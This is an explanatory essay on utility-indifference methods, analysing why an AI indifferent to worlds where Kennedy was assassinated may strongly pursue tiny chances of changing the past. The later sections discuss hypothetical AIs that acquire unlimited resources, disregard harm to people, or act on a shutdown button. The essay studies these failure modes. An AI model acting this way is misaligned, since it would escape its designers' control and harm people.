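# Why an AI that assigns a tiny probability to influencing a past event may be strongly motivated to act on it

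## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

One of the stranger puzzles in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, concerns an AI and the 1963 assassination of President John F. Kennedy. Imagine an AI that values all worlds where Kennedy was assassinated equally, however well or badly things go in them, and prefers some outcomes to others only in worlds where he was not. It accepts the historical record, so it is almost certain that he was assassinated, but it sees a minute chance that its own actions could influence whether he was. The AI might put enormous effort into acting on that chance, which most people would ignore, because if Kennedy was assassinated, nothing else it could do makes any difference to what it values.

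The idea comes from a comment on Stuart Armstrong's *JFK was not assassinated*, an essay dated 27 April 2016 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The essay is about a different agent, one that cannot believe the assassination happened, and the comment is hard to follow without knowing how the discussion moved from that agent to the one just described. Both the essay and the comment rely on a little probability theory.

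### Worlds, probabilities and utilities

A possible world is a complete way things could go, including both past and future. An agent doesn't know which world it is in, so it spreads probability over many of them. The probability of a statement is the total probability of the worlds where it is true, and an AI "believes" a statement only in the sense that this total is high. The argument here concerns the statement that nobody assassinated Kennedy, which this report calls the condition, or N.

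Conditional probability is what remains after throwing some worlds away. To find the probability of A given B, discard every world where B is false and rescale the rest so that they add up to one:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Suppose the N-worlds have a total probability of one in a million, and in a quarter of that total an actor died in Dallas in the president's place. The actor story then has a probability of one in four million overall, but one in four given N. An agent that for whatever reason plans only for N-worlds has to take the story seriously, and most of the odd behaviour described below comes from this increase in probability. Agents learn from evidence by the same operation, called Bayesian updating, in which they discard the worlds that conflict with what they have seen and rescale the probabilities of the rest.

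A utility function gives each world a number, higher for worlds the agent prefers. The expected utility of a plan is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility, and an expected-utility maximiser picks the plan with the largest sum. A plan that yields 10 for certain has an expected utility of 10. A plan that yields 100 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 20, so the maximiser gambles. Adding 7 to every utility turns the expected utilities into 17 and 27, and multiplying every utility by 3 instead turns them into 30 and 60, so the maximiser still gambles. In general, adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by a positive number, changes no choice, so neither a utility of zero nor the size of the unit has any special meaning. The change must be the same in every world, because adding utility only in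 some worlds can alter what an agent does if the agent can affect which worlds it is likely to end up in.

The AI in the Kennedy argument has what can be called a conditional utility function. Its utility varies among worlds where the condition holds and equals a constant, c, everywhere else. Write u for the part that varies. The expected utility of a plan is then

P(N) × (expected value of u, given N) + (1 − P(N)) × c

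If no available plan can change P(N), the second term and the multiplier in front of the first term are the same for every plan. Both drop out by the rule about constants and positive multipliers, so the AI chooses whatever plan does best given N, whether N has a probability of one half or one in a trillion. Such an AI is in a state of effective disbelief, meaning that it behaves as if the assassination were impossible while still assigning it its true probability. If it answers honestly, it will give the same odds on N as a historian, even though its behavior looks irrational.

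### An agent that cannot believe in the assassination

Armstrong's essay begins with an agent that assigns the assassination a prior probability of zero, meaning its probability before the agent looks at any evidence. Updating only rescales existing probabilities, so zero stays zero, and no film, witness or autopsy report will ever convince this agent. The essay is interesting because other things do change.

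If the agent were in charge of the president's security before the shooting, it would send the Secret Service home, believing there was nothing to guard against. In the first hours afterwards, it would reject all evidence of Kennedy's death, insisting that somebody faked the films, the witnesses were deluded, and the body belonged to a twin or an actor. As the evidence piled up, it would have to suppose a conspiracy large enough to manufacture all of it. It would even treat rival conspiracy theories as false flags planted by the real conspirators, because those theories all assume that he was killed.

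Then, in Armstrong's telling, the agent slowly begins to act like everyone else. Every attempt to expose the plot fails, so the agent stops expecting a confession or a discovery that overturns the accepted story. Conspirators this skilled will presumably keep succeeding, so it comes to predict that the next archival document will support that story too. If it keeps digging, it may abandon the conspiracy theory and decide that Oswald missed and that, by a miracle, the president's head exploded at the same instant from unrelated natural causes. A world with one miracle might have others, so the agent looks for them. It finds none, and concludes that a single, unrepeatable and physically undetectable miracle took place in Dallas.

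Some invented numbers illustrate how a miracle can become more probable than a conspiracy. Suppose the conspiracy has a prior of one in a million, and each serious inquiry has a 90% chance of exposing it if it exists. Suppose the miracle has a prior of one in 10²⁰, and no inquiry can expose it. Each inquiry that finds nothing divides the conspiracy's weight by ten and leaves the miracle's unchanged. After fourteen such inquiries the two are equally probable, and after fifteen the miracle is ten times as probable. An ordinary investigator would never notice this, because a third explanation, that Oswald shot the president, is astronomically more probable than either. The denier cannot accept that explanation, so it has to choose the least improbable of those left.

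By the end, the agent's forecasts are almost indistinguishable from those of someone who accepts the standard account. Armstrong calls the miracle a "scrambling point", where two different pasts, one with an assassination and one without, lead to the same future, in which everything looks as if the assassination happened. The agent still holds a false belief, but only about one moment in 1963, and the zero prior is undone "not in theory but in practice". Getting there takes a lot of investigation, and one reply in the discussion argues that the errors are worst at intermediate levels. According to that reply, an agent that investigates a little comes to believe in superhumanly efficient government plots, one that investigates a lot comes to believe in miracles generally, and only a massive investigation narrows these down to one specific miracle. The reply adds that, for most people, disbelief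 in the assassination would hardly matter in the first place.

Other readers objected to the set-up. People whose reasoning leads to a conclusion they can't accept can go back and withdraw an assumption, and one commenter thought any fallible reasoner should be able to do the same. The objection is fair as advice on how to build a reasoner, but it does not affect the essay's result, which is about an agent that can change its beliefs only by Bayesian updating.

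### From disbelief to indifference

Armstrong was thinking about such agents because he wanted an oracle, an AI built only to answer questions, to write each answer as if nobody would read it. A commenter, V_V, doubted that this pretence would last, because a clever enough oracle would realise that anyone who builds an oracle wants to read its messages. It might then guess that its builders had planted a false belief in it, and act like the Kennedy denier, formally holding the belief but behaving as if it did not.

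Armstrong replied to this objection that he was not giving the oracle false beliefs. It would know that people read its messages in most worlds, but it would receive no utility from those worlds and so would not care about them. His reply therefore described an agent with unusual utilities instead of unusual probabilities.

Armstrong illustrated the difference with a coin. If an agent starts with a prior of 2/3 that a fair coin will land heads, its estimate gets closer to 1/2 as it studies the coin and the physics of tossing. If the designer instead leaves the agent's beliefs alone and doubles its reward in worlds where the coin lands heads, the agent bets as though heads had a probability of 2/3, even though it believes heads and tails are equally likely. It will keep doing so however much it learns, because it has no mistaken belief for the evidence to correct. According to Armstrong, changing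 the prior and changing the utility are equivalent only at the extreme, where the designer sets the probability or the utility of one event to zero.

The Kennedy case is at that extreme. The agent that cannot believe in the assassination can be redescribed in terms of utilities as one that believes in it as firmly as anyone but has the same utility in every world where it happened. That constant can be set to zero, since the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary.

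V_V was not satisfied, and argued that if the AI plans around an event as though its probability were quite different from the real one, its designers have given it a false belief, whatever they call it. Another commenter, gjm, defended the proposal on the grounds that the designers don't deceive the AI about how common the event is, but only make it indifferent to the worlds where the event doesn't occur. But gjm called this merely arguable, because an AI that plans on the event happening, and tends to answer "yes" when asked whether it will happen, may not be usefully different from one that believes it will.

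A further exchange addressed whether an AI that merely behaves as if it believed a statement would also act on the stranger conclusions a real believer would draw from it. Armstrong answered that this depends on what the AI has seen. In the Kennedy example, before the motorcade reaches Dallas, nearly all the N-worlds are ordinary ones in which the president has an uneventful day, and the AI plans for those. It can neglect the tiny fraction in which Kennedy lives but every record of the period shows him as dead. Once the AI has seen those records, the ordinary N-worlds are ruled out and only the tiny fraction remains, so it starts to plan for a gigantic deception. It does this "on the off-chance", in Armstrong's phrase, while knowing that Kennedy almost certainly died.

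For this analysis, he told readers to "assume for the moment that it can't affect the probability" of the condition. The comment that gives this topic its name is about what happens when that assumption doesn't hold.

### The comment

The comment was probably written by gjm, whose other comments in the thread restate the proposal similarly. It begins by summarizing the proposal, in which an AI whose utility is constant across all worlds where the assassination happened has no reason to care about those worlds and will try to do well in the others. Given enough evidence, those other worlds will look almost exactly like worlds where Kennedy really was killed. The comment then adds that if the AI sees even a tiny chance of influencing whether the assassination took place, "it may be extraordinarily keen to do so".

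The commenter explains why by imagining the AI's reasoning. The AI considers what the world could be like, given everything it has seen, if Kennedy was not assassinated. Either the assassination never happened and an extraordinarily effective conspiracy has made it look as though it did, or it did happen and can somehow be changed. Changing it would take "weird physics", which is extremely improbable, but by this stage so is the conspiracy. So the AI decides, "I had better start looking for ways to make this one of them", meaning that it will try to make the actual world one where Kennedy was not assassinated, even if it is not one already.

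That is nearly the whole argument, which takes up a few sentences in a forum thread. It includes no formula and no account of what the weird physics might be. Its conclusion is only that the AI "may" be keen. It leaves out what the AI would gain in a world where Kennedy lived, and how hard the AI ought to try, which depends on that gain.

The comment's comparison is sound as far as it goes. A person who hears of a scheme to undo the assassination dismisses it because Kennedy is almost certainly dead for good. The AI disregards the worlds where he is dead for good, because they are all worth c to it whatever it does, and compares the scheme only with the conspiracy. Suppose the evidence leaves the conspiracy with a probability of one in 10²⁰, and the probability of a past the AI could successfully change is one in 10²². A historian would round both to zero, but to the AI the scheme is a hundredth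 as likely as its only rival, which makes it an ordinary long shot. More evidence that Oswald killed Kennedy makes the scheme look even better by comparison. A newly discovered photograph of the shooting, for example, counts against the conspiracy, because the conspirators would have had to forge it, but not against a world where Oswald killed Kennedy and the past can be changed, because that world would contain the photograph too. The argument is the same as the earlier one about conspiracy and miracle, with altered history in place of the miracle.

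The two possibilities differ in a way the miracle story does not cover. If conspirators faked the assassination, N is true whatever the AI does, and the AI can only make the best of a world it already values. If the assassination was real but reversible, N is false unless the AI acts and succeeds. The AI's choice then affects P(N), so P(N) no longer drops out of the calculation, and not believing in the assassination is no longer equivalent to not caring about the worlds where it happened. Armstrong's original denier would never look for a way to save Kennedy, because it is already certain that nobody killed him. The AI with the conditional utility function knows that he is almost certainly dead, which gives it a reason to look. This also answers gjm's doubt about whether behaving as if something were true can be told apart from believing it. Perhaps it can't while the past is fixed, but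 the two kinds of agent act differently once they think they might have some influence over the past.

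## Why does a tiny probability not weaken the motive?

A person who thinks a scheme has a one-in-a-trillion chance of working usually drops it, because the same time and money could go to something with far better odds. The AI in the Kennedy argument has no option with better odds, because its alternatives also have value only in N-worlds. A short derivation makes this precise and shows how much influence the AI must have before it starts to care.

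Let a stand for any plan open to the AI. The earlier formula for expected utility needs one change, because a plan may now alter the probability of N:

EU(a) = P(N given a) × (expected value of u, given N and a) + (1 − P(N given a)) × c

Multiplying out the last term and collecting everything that contains P(N given a) leaves

EU(a) = c + P(N given a) × G(a)

where G(a), the plan's stake, is the expected value of u given N and a, minus c. The stake measures how much better the plan does in worlds where nobody assassinated Kennedy than the flat value c that applies everywhere else. So a plan can improve the AI's prospects by making the N-worlds better or by making them more probable, and in no other way. Assume for now that every plan worth considering has a positive stake, which depends on where the designer sets c.

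### When no plan can change the probability

If the past is closed, P(N given a) equals the baseline probability p for every plan, so each plan's expected utility is c + p × G(a). With p at 10⁻¹⁵, a plan with a stake of 100 has an expected utility of c + 10⁻¹³, and a plan with a stake of 50 has c + 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Subtracting c from both and multiplying by 10¹⁵ gives 100 and 50, the same values as if N were certain, so even this small gap can motivate the AI. Only when p is zero does the AI have no reason to prefer one plan to another, because every plan is then worth c.

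This is compatible with the standard theory of rational choice, which depends on an axiom called independence. Under this axiom, which Wei Dai states informally in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, what an agent prefers to happen in one possible world doesn't depend on what it thinks happens in the others. For example, someone who would rather have an apple than an orange if a coin lands heads should still prefer the apple whichever fruit they would get for tails. Similarly, the AI can rank its plans by how they turn out in the N-worlds without considering the assassination worlds. It needs no other ranking because the assassination worlds are all worth the same to it.

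Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, prove the result for an agent that alternates between observing and acting for a fixed number of turns. The agent's policy is a rule that selects its next action after any history of observations and actions. A reward function R assigns a number to each complete history. The indicator of an event Z, written I_Z, is the probability that Z happened, given a complete history. It can be a fraction because even a complete history may leave it uncertain whether Z happened, as an AI's records of 1963 always will. Z is unriggable if, after any history, the expected value of I_Z is the same under every policy.

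Theorem 13 of the paper concerns unriggable events. An agent that maximises R while acting as if Z were impossible behaves in the same way as an agent with accurate probabilities that maximises

R′ = I_Z × c + (1 − I_Z) × R

If Z is the assassination, then R′ is the Kennedy AI's conditional utility function, and the theorem proves that the AI is in effective disbelief.

The proof sets two calculations side by side. An agent that disbelieves in Z uses probabilities conditional on Z not happening. Call the value it arrives at for a policy V. An agent with accurate probabilities and reward R′ arrives at

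P(Z) × c + P(not Z) × V

where both probabilities take account of the history so far. Because Z is unriggable, neither depends on the policy. The second agent's figure is therefore V multiplied by one constant and shifted by another, and the same policy comes out best for both. New evidence will change the two probabilities, but at each later point they are again constants that no policy can move, so the match lasts for as long as the agent operates.

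Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with a bet. An agent convinced that a coin can only land tails will bet on tails at any odds. An agent without this conviction will do the same if it receives a fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads, because losing the bet doesn't change its reward. By the same reasoning, the Kennedy AI would bet everything it owns against a penny that the assassination never happened, even though it agrees with its opponent that it will almost certainly lose.

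### Trading probability for utility

Making the utility constant in some worlds is the extreme case of a milder manipulation, which Armstrong had worked out in *Utility vs Probability*, a post earlier than his Kennedy essay. Let X be an event the AI cannot affect, and let the AI choose between two plans, α and ω. The advantage of α over ω is

P(X) × (advantage given X) + P(not X) × (advantage given not X)

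Doubling the odds on X doubles the first term relative to the second. Doubling every utility in the X-worlds and leaving the odds alone does the same. The two results differ only by a normalising constant, which is the same for both plans, so the AI makes the same choice either way. The proof works for any other factor and any number of plans.

It also explains the 2/3 in Armstrong's later coin example, since doubling the reward for heads turns real odds of 1 to 1 into effective odds of 2 to 1. Multiplying the utilities in the tails-worlds by zero instead makes the effective odds on heads infinite, so the AI acts as if tails were impossible (effective disbelief).

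A reader of the post asked how one of these manipulations could be dangerous and the other safe if they lead to the same choices in every case. Armstrong answered that the proposals he had heard for giving an AI false beliefs all seemed to fail, so changing the utilities felt safer. He then gave a better reason, that changing one probability means changing many related ones to keep them consistent, while changing the utilities does not. The reader replied that a standard way to make X more probable is to scale up the probability of every world in which X is true, and that this is equivalent to Armstrong's procedure.

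Armstrong later contrasts the altered prior, whose effect fades as the AI gathers evidence, with the doubled reward, whose effect doesn't. The reply limits this contrast, because it depends on how the designer produces the 2/3. An AI that suspects the coin is bent will change its estimate after studying the coin. But suppose the designer doubles the prior of every world in which the coin lands heads, whether the coin is bent or fair. Among the worlds with a fair coin, heads-worlds still outweigh tails-worlds by two to one, so learning that the coin is fair leaves the AI's estimate at 2/3. This AI and the one with the doubled reward will make the same bets however much they learn.

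An observer who sees only an agent's choices therefore can't tell odd beliefs from odd values. Dai's essay reports more generally that the same preferences can be split into probabilities and utilities in more than one way. Economists have the same problem with health insurance. Someone who buys a large policy may expect to fall ill, or may have more use for money when ill, and the purchase alone doesn't show which.

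These equivalences hold only while the AI cannot change the probability of X. If it can, the designer's choice of where to put the zero of the utility scale before multiplying becomes very important, as *Utility vs Probability* also points out.

### When a plan can change the probability

Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example of an agent whose reward depends on an event it can influence. A robot at a concert venue gives wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink, and later serves at the bar. It loses a point each time it asks a guest for ID. A human checks one guest in a hundred, corrects any mistake and docks the robot a point for it. At the bar, the robot gains a point for serving a guest with a wristband and loses one for serving a guest without one. Half the guests are old enough, and a guest's appearance correctly indicates whether they are old enough two times in three.

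If the robot gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough, it averages about 0.50 points per guest. If it gives one to everybody, it averages 0.99, so it does that. At the bar, the robot gets nothing for a guest without a wristband, whatever it does, just as the AI gets c in a world where Kennedy was assassinated. Giving everybody a wristband raises the probability of the event that matters from 1/2 to 199/200 and adds very little in penalties.

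The Kennedy AI faces the same choice with much smaller numbers. Suppose it has an ordinary plan, O, that leaves the probability of N at p, and an influence plan, I, that raises it to p + δ. Under the ordinary plan, it puts all its resources into making things go well in case Kennedy really did survive. Under the influence plan, it diverts some of them to looking for a way into the past, so it can do less with an N-world if it turns out to be in one. The expected utilities are

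EU(O) = c + p × G(O)

EU(I) = c + (p + δ) × G(I)

and the influence plan is better when

(p + δ) / p > G(O) / G(I)

The left side is the factor by which the influence plan multiplies the probability of N, and the right side is the factor by which it shrinks the stake. The left side equals 1 + δ/p, so the influence δ matters only relative to the baseline probability p.

If p = 10⁻¹⁵ and δ = 10⁻¹², the influence plan makes N 1,001 times as probable, so it is the better plan unless it cuts the stake by a factor of more than 1,001. The AI would give up as much as 99.9% of its stake to pursue a one-in-a-trillion chance. If δ is instead 10⁻¹⁸, the plan makes N only 1.001 times as probable. The AI would then give up at most 0.1% of its stake, so it has little motive to pursue the plan. In general, the largest share it would give up is δ / (p + δ).

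A patient with a deadly illness could reason in the same way. Suppose the patient has one chance in 2,000 of surviving, no heirs, and no use for money except while alive. A surgeon offers an operation that raises the chance to slightly over one in two. The patient should be willing to give up to 99.9% of the good that the money could do them, because without the operation the money is almost certain to be useless to them. Here p is 1/2,000 and δ is 1/2, each 500 billion times as large as in the Kennedy example, but the ratio δ/p is 1,000 in both cases, so the answer is the same.

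Few people would find the patient unreasonable. The AI looks unreasonable to the people watching it because they have a great deal to lose in the worlds where Kennedy died. A historian, for example, might value a rescued Kennedy a million times as much as one pleasant day. Because the historian is almost certain to get the pleasant day, a one-in-a-trillion (10⁻¹²) chance of rescuing Kennedy is worth only a millionth of that day, or less than a tenth of a second. The AI's alternatives, however, have value to it only in worlds with a total probability of 10⁻¹⁵, so a 10⁻¹² chance of rescuing Kennedy is large by comparison.

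The AI doesn't need a large payoff either. If every stake were a billion times smaller, the ratio G(O)/G(I) would be the same. The case therefore differs from bets on vast payoffs, such as the donation in *Tiny probabilities of great value* that has a 1% chance of saving a thousand people.

An AI that wrongly thinks it might be able to influence the past has the same motive as one that is correct, because the p and δ in the inequality are the AI's own figures. Armstrong and O'Rourke make a similar point about their methods, which assume an agent that knows the true probabilities. They warn that where the agent's estimates differ from the truth, a designer has to apply the methods to the estimates.

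Being willing to give up 99.9% of the stake is different from actually giving it up. Suppose the AI can divide its resources, putting a share x into influence and keeping the rest for the N-worlds. Let its stake be proportional to what it keeps, and its influence proportional to x, reaching a maximum of D if it spends everything. It then wants the x that makes (p + D × x) × (1 − x) as large as possible, which is

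x = 1/2 − p / (2D)

or zero if that is negative. With D a thousand times p, the AI spends just under half its resources on trying to change the past. Beyond that point it would be making N more probable while keeping too little to make N worth having. If D is no larger than p, it spends nothing. The result is sensitive to the assumptions. When extra resources add less and less to the stake, so that it grows only as their square root, the best share rises to about two thirds. "Extraordinarily keen", the original commenter's phrase, is fair for an AI in either position, though neither one gives the past everything it has.

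G(I) also hides a distinction, because it averages over N-worlds where somebody faked the assassination and N-worlds where the AI undid it. Written out in full, the influence plan is worth

c + p × (stake if faked) + δ × (stake if undone)

When δ is much larger than p, nearly all the value comes from the last term. So even a large δ gives the AI a motive only if it expects a world where Kennedy is rescued to be worth more to it than c.

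### How evidence shifts the balance

Evidence about the assassination changes the AI's estimate of p much more than its estimate of δ. Suppose the AI starts with a probability p of 10⁻³ that somebody faked the assassination, and an influence δ of 10⁻¹². It then examines independent items, such as films and medical records, each of which is ten times as likely to exist if the assassination was real. Each item cuts p about tenfold, but δ stays at 10⁻¹² because a real but reversible assassination would leave the same evidence.

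| Items examined | p | δ/p | Largest share of its stake the AI would give up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ | 0.0000001% |
| 6 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.1 | 9% |
| 9 | 10⁻¹² | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 10⁻¹³ | 10 | 91% |
| 12 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1,000 | 99.9% |

After nine items the two are equal, and after twelve δ is a thousand times larger. This happens because the alternative has become less promising, while the scheme is no more likely to work than it was at the start. To an observer, the change would look abrupt and badly timed, because an AI that had ignored the idea through eight pieces of evidence would become absorbed in it after two or three more, all of which merely confirmed what everybody already believed. Evidence about physics can have the opposite effect. If an experiment rules out most of the conceivable ways to influence the past and δ falls tenfold, that cancels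 the effect of one item about the assassination.

The table can't go on forever, because new evidence eventually stops counting against fakery. Evidence lowers the probability of a hypothesis only if it is less likely under that hypothesis than under its rivals. Ordinary conspirators make mistakes, so a flawless autopsy report is evidence against fakery by them. But conspirators good enough to forge everything perfectly would be expected to produce a flawless report, so it doesn't change the probability of perfect fakery. As evidence accumulates, p falls towards the prior probability of perfect fakery, but not below it.

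If the prior probability of perfect fakery is 10⁻¹⁰, the probability of the clumsier conspiracies falls to the same level after seven items of evidence, and p soon settles at a floor of 10⁻¹⁰, however many films turn up. With δ at 10⁻¹², the ratio of δ to p never exceeds 1/100, and the AI never gives up more than about 1% of its stake. If the prior is 10⁻²⁰ instead, the floor is far below δ and the crossover comes after nine items, as in the table. The evidence can therefore strongly motivate the AI to change the past only if δ is above the floor. The undetectable miracle that Armstrong's Kennedy denier settles on also contributes to the floor, because no evidence can make it less likely.

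How high the floor is depends on the AI's priors, but there is some reason to expect it to be high. Even if nobody forged anything in Dallas, the AI's archive might be corrupt, its memories might be false, or somebody might have trained it on an invented history in which Kennedy dies. More evidence from the same archive would not help rule these out. An AI could reasonably think any of them far more probable than a way of altering 1963, in which case p stops falling well above δ. The AI would then focus on worlds where its records are wrong, which is strange but is not an attempt to change the past. Whether the AI becomes keen to change the past depends on whether a false record or a reversible past is more improbable, which nobody in the thread tries to settle.

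### What the AI would do

An AI near the crossover has a strong reason to investigate before committing to a plan. Suppose p and δ are equal, and trying to change the past would use up half the AI's stake. The ordinary plan delivers the full stake if somebody faked the assassination and nothing if it was real but reversible. The influence plan delivers half the stake in either case, so the two plans have the same expected gain. If the AI first does a study that uses 1% of its stake and reveals which situation it is in, it can follow the ordinary plan if the assassination was faked and the influence plan if it was real but reversible. Its expected gain is then about 48% higher than under either plan alone.

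By far the most likely outcome is that the study finds neither, because Oswald shot Kennedy and nothing can be done about it. The AI can disregard the cost in that case, since the world is worth c anyway. An empty result doesn't end the search unless the study was infallible. It only lowers the probability of whatever the study would have detected, and the AI moves on to the best remaining possibility. The AI loses interest in the past once failures have brought δ well below p. A human investigator would have stopped long before then, having decided that the idea had become absurd.

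The AI would also want resources, either after its inquiry or alongside it. Computing power and energy would help with almost any study or scheme, and would help the AI do well in a world where the conspiracy was real. Nick Bostrom (2014) argues in chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* that an AI with a final goal such as making paperclips would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats to itself. The Kennedy AI has the same reason. It also lacks one of the usual restraints, because harm to other people in worlds where Kennedy died makes no difference to it, and the actual world is almost certainly one of those.

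The same chapter of *Superintelligence* describes an agent quite similar to the Kennedy AI. A designer might ask an AI for only a million paperclips to keep it from turning everything into paperclips, but Bostrom doubts that it would stop there, because a reasonable AI "never assigns exactly zero probability to it having failed to achieve its goal". Counting the paperclips again therefore has a higher expected utility than halting. *Superintelligence 12*, a discussion post for an online reading group on the book, makes the same point with an agent that wants only ten paperclips. After it has apparently made them, it always values becoming more certain that there are ten over doing nothing.

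The probability of failure drops out here just as p did. Let ε be the probability that the batch is short, and q(a) the probability that plan a would find and make good the shortfall if there is one. With a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure,

EU(a) = (1 − ε) + ε × q(a)

The batch is already either short or not, so ε is the same for every plan. The agent therefore picks the plan with the highest q, whether ε is one in ten or one in 10³⁰, and behaves as if it had failed. Each successful recount lowers ε without weakening the motive for another check. The next check has to be of a different kind, though, because whatever fooled the agent once would probably fool it again. The Kennedy denier similarly moves from ordinary conspiracies to miracles.

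Bostrom's agent does not need to influence the past, because it can add a missing paperclip now. *Superintelligence 12* suggests that short time horizons should make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable to an AI, but a deadline could still leave the agent strongly motivated to influence the past. Suppose the paperclips count only if they exist by noon. After noon, no plan that affects only the future can make up a shortfall, so q is zero for all such plans and the agent has no reason to keep counting. But its success or failure is now a past event, as the assassination is for the Kennedy AI. If the agent sees any chance of influencing what happened before noon, a plan to do so beats every other, because the others are all worth the same and the agent gives up nothing it values by pursuing it.

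## When does the motive disappear, reverse or lose to other aims?

The derivation so far assumes that every plan worth considering has a positive stake, meaning that the AI expects a world where Kennedy survived to be worth more than c. This isn't guaranteed, because the designer chooses c. If c is set too high, the AI would prefer Kennedy dead.

### Where the constant sits

While P(N) is fixed, the size of c doesn't affect what the AI does, because the AI gets c in the assassination worlds whatever it does. The designer could set c at plus or minus a billion and get the same behaviour. It is therefore a mistake to weigh c against p multiplied by what the AI can get in N-worlds. With p at 10⁻¹⁵, a value of 60 in N-worlds and a c of 1, someone who compared 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ with 1 would wrongly conclude that the AI is better off doing nothing.

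*Utility vs Probability* discusses this freedom under the name "utility translating". The location of zero doesn't affect how doubling the utilities in N-worlds changes the AI's choice, even though doubling moves every other number away from zero. The choice depends only on the gap in utility between plans, and doubling the utilities doubles that gap wherever zero is.

This is no longer enough once a plan can change P(N). Suppose that in N-worlds one plan gives 10 and another gives 14, and that in all other worlds both give 12. Doubling the N-world figures gives 20 and 28, so the gap grows from 4 to 8. If we first subtract 20 from every utility, which by itself changes no choice, the N-world figures become −10 and −6, and the figure for the other worlds becomes −8. Doubling the N-world figures then gives −20 and −12, so the gap is again 8. Without the subtraction, an AI following the better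 plan wants N to be true, because it gets 28 if N is true and 12 if it is false. With the subtraction, it wants N to be false, because it gets −12 if N is true and −8 if it is false.

The designer of the Kennedy AI multiplies the utilities of the assassination worlds by zero, which moves them all to the designer's chosen zero point. Choosing the zero point is therefore the same as choosing c. Suppose the AI expects an N-world to have a utility of 60, and a plan that sacrifices nothing would raise P(N) by 10⁻¹².

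| c | Stake | Change in expected utility | What the AI wants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | +6 × 10⁻¹¹ | N to be true |
| 50 | 10 | +10⁻¹¹ | N to be true |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| 100 | −40 | −4 × 10⁻¹¹ | N to be false |

The first two AIs want the same thing, but the second would give up less for it. An AI willing to give up 99.9% of its stake would let the value of an N-world fall from 60 to 0.06 if c is 0, but only to 50.01 if c is 50.

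The sign can also change while c stays fixed, because the 60 is the AI's own estimate of how well it would do in an N-world. With c at 50, a weak AI that expects only 40 from an N-world wants N to be false. If it later acquires enough resources to expect 60, it wants N to be true. An AI can lose its indifference just as easily. *Utility vs Probability* gives the example of an AI that has no overall preference about how a coin lands until somebody it dislikes bets on the result.

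The average value of N-worlds can also mislead. A world where somebody faked the assassination may be worth 60, while one where the AI undid it may be worth only 30 because the rescue used up so many resources. If c is 50, the AI would be glad to learn that Kennedy had survived, but it would not rescue him.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) restates a similar theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an AI with a shutdown button. The AI can leave the button alone, press it, or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Given six assumptions about its preferences and planning, the AI reliably prevents the press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and reliably presses the button if it prefers what it expects after a press. The size of the change in probability makes no difference, because one assumption is that the AI is indifferent between histories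 that differ only in what it did about the button, so interfering has no downside. The Kennedy AI has to divert resources to influence the past, so the size of δ relative to p matters as well as the sign of the stake.

The reversed motive is also much weaker than the original one, at least after 1963. An AI with c at 100 wants Kennedy to have been assassinated, and he almost certainly was. The worlds where he wasn't, such as those where somebody faked his death, have a total probability of 10⁻¹⁵. To make N false in one of them, the AI would have to influence the past so that he was assassinated. If it has a one-in-a-trillion chance of succeeding, trying lowers P(N) by only a trillionth of its already tiny value, so the AI would sacrifice almost nothing to try. By contrast, a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing the assassination in the far more probable worlds where it happened raises P(N)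 a thousandfold. An AI that wants N to be false therefore mostly ignores the past and makes the best of whatever N-worlds there are, much as it would if it had no influence over the past.

On the morning of the motorcade, before the shooting, N is still probable, and anyone near the president can change its probability by ordinary means. Armstrong's denier would send the Secret Service home, an AI with c at 0 would keep them at their posts, and an AI with c at 100 would help Oswald.

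### An AI with other aims

The Kennedy AI may sound like one that is very fond of the president, but fondness would not produce the motive. Suppose an AI values ordinary goods, g, in every world, and also gives a weight w to Kennedy's survival. Its expected utility is

EU(a) = (expected value of g, given a) + w × P(N given a)

An influence plan that raises P(N) by δ is worth w × δ to this AI, minus the value of any ordinary goods it sacrifices. The benefit now depends only on the absolute size of δ, which is minute, and not on the baseline probability, so further evidence that Oswald killed Kennedy no longer makes the plan more attractive.

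This AI is in much the same position as the historian who could have a pleasant day instead. Even if w equals the value of a thousand human lives, a δ of 10⁻¹² makes the influence plan worth about two and a half seconds of an eighty-year life. To justify a plan that meant losing one life, w would have to exceed a trillion lives, several times the number of people who have ever lived.

Thorstad makes a related objection to arguments that AIs will resist shutdown. Staying switched on may help an AI achieve one of its goals without helping it achieve its goals as a whole, because staying on may conflict with some of the others. Predicting what the AI will do therefore requires assumptions about what its goals are and how much each one counts. Similarly, influencing the past would serve an AI's wish for Kennedy to have lived, but if the AI has other wishes, we can infer little from this about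 what it will do.

The original argument therefore works only if the AI has almost nothing else to care about. Suppose the designer's constant is slightly imperfect, so that the AI cares about ordinary goods in the assassination worlds, but only ε times as much as it does about the same goods in N-worlds. Moving resources from ordinary uses to changing the past then gains roughly δ per unit of goods and loses roughly ε. If δ is 10⁻¹², the AI stops trying to change the past once it cares about goods in the assassination worlds more than a trillionth as much as it does about the same goods in N-worlds.

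An even smaller ε is enough to stop effective disbelief. Preparing for a world where somebody faked the assassination gains only p per unit of goods, so if p is 10⁻¹⁵, any ε above 10⁻¹⁵ stops the AI from preparing. If ε lies between these two limits, the AI ignores the chance of a faked assassination but still tries to change the past.

Ordinary aims protect against the motive only while the AI can still advance them. An AI that runs a library until 2030, and also mildly wishes that Kennedy had lived, will spend its time on the library. In 2031, if it is still switched on and no plan can affect how well the library did, the wish is the only aim it can still act on. The influence plan is still worth only w × δ, but the AI no longer has to give up anything it values to pursue it.

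### When every plan has the same influence

The AI has a motive to influence N only if some of its plans make N more probable than others do. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that somebody in the distant future will undo the assassination, whatever the AI does now. This makes P(N) much higher, but equally so under every plan, so the AI can't raise it by choosing one plan over another. The AI therefore prepares for N-worlds, in most of which somebody else rescues Kennedy, but doesn't attempt the rescue itself.

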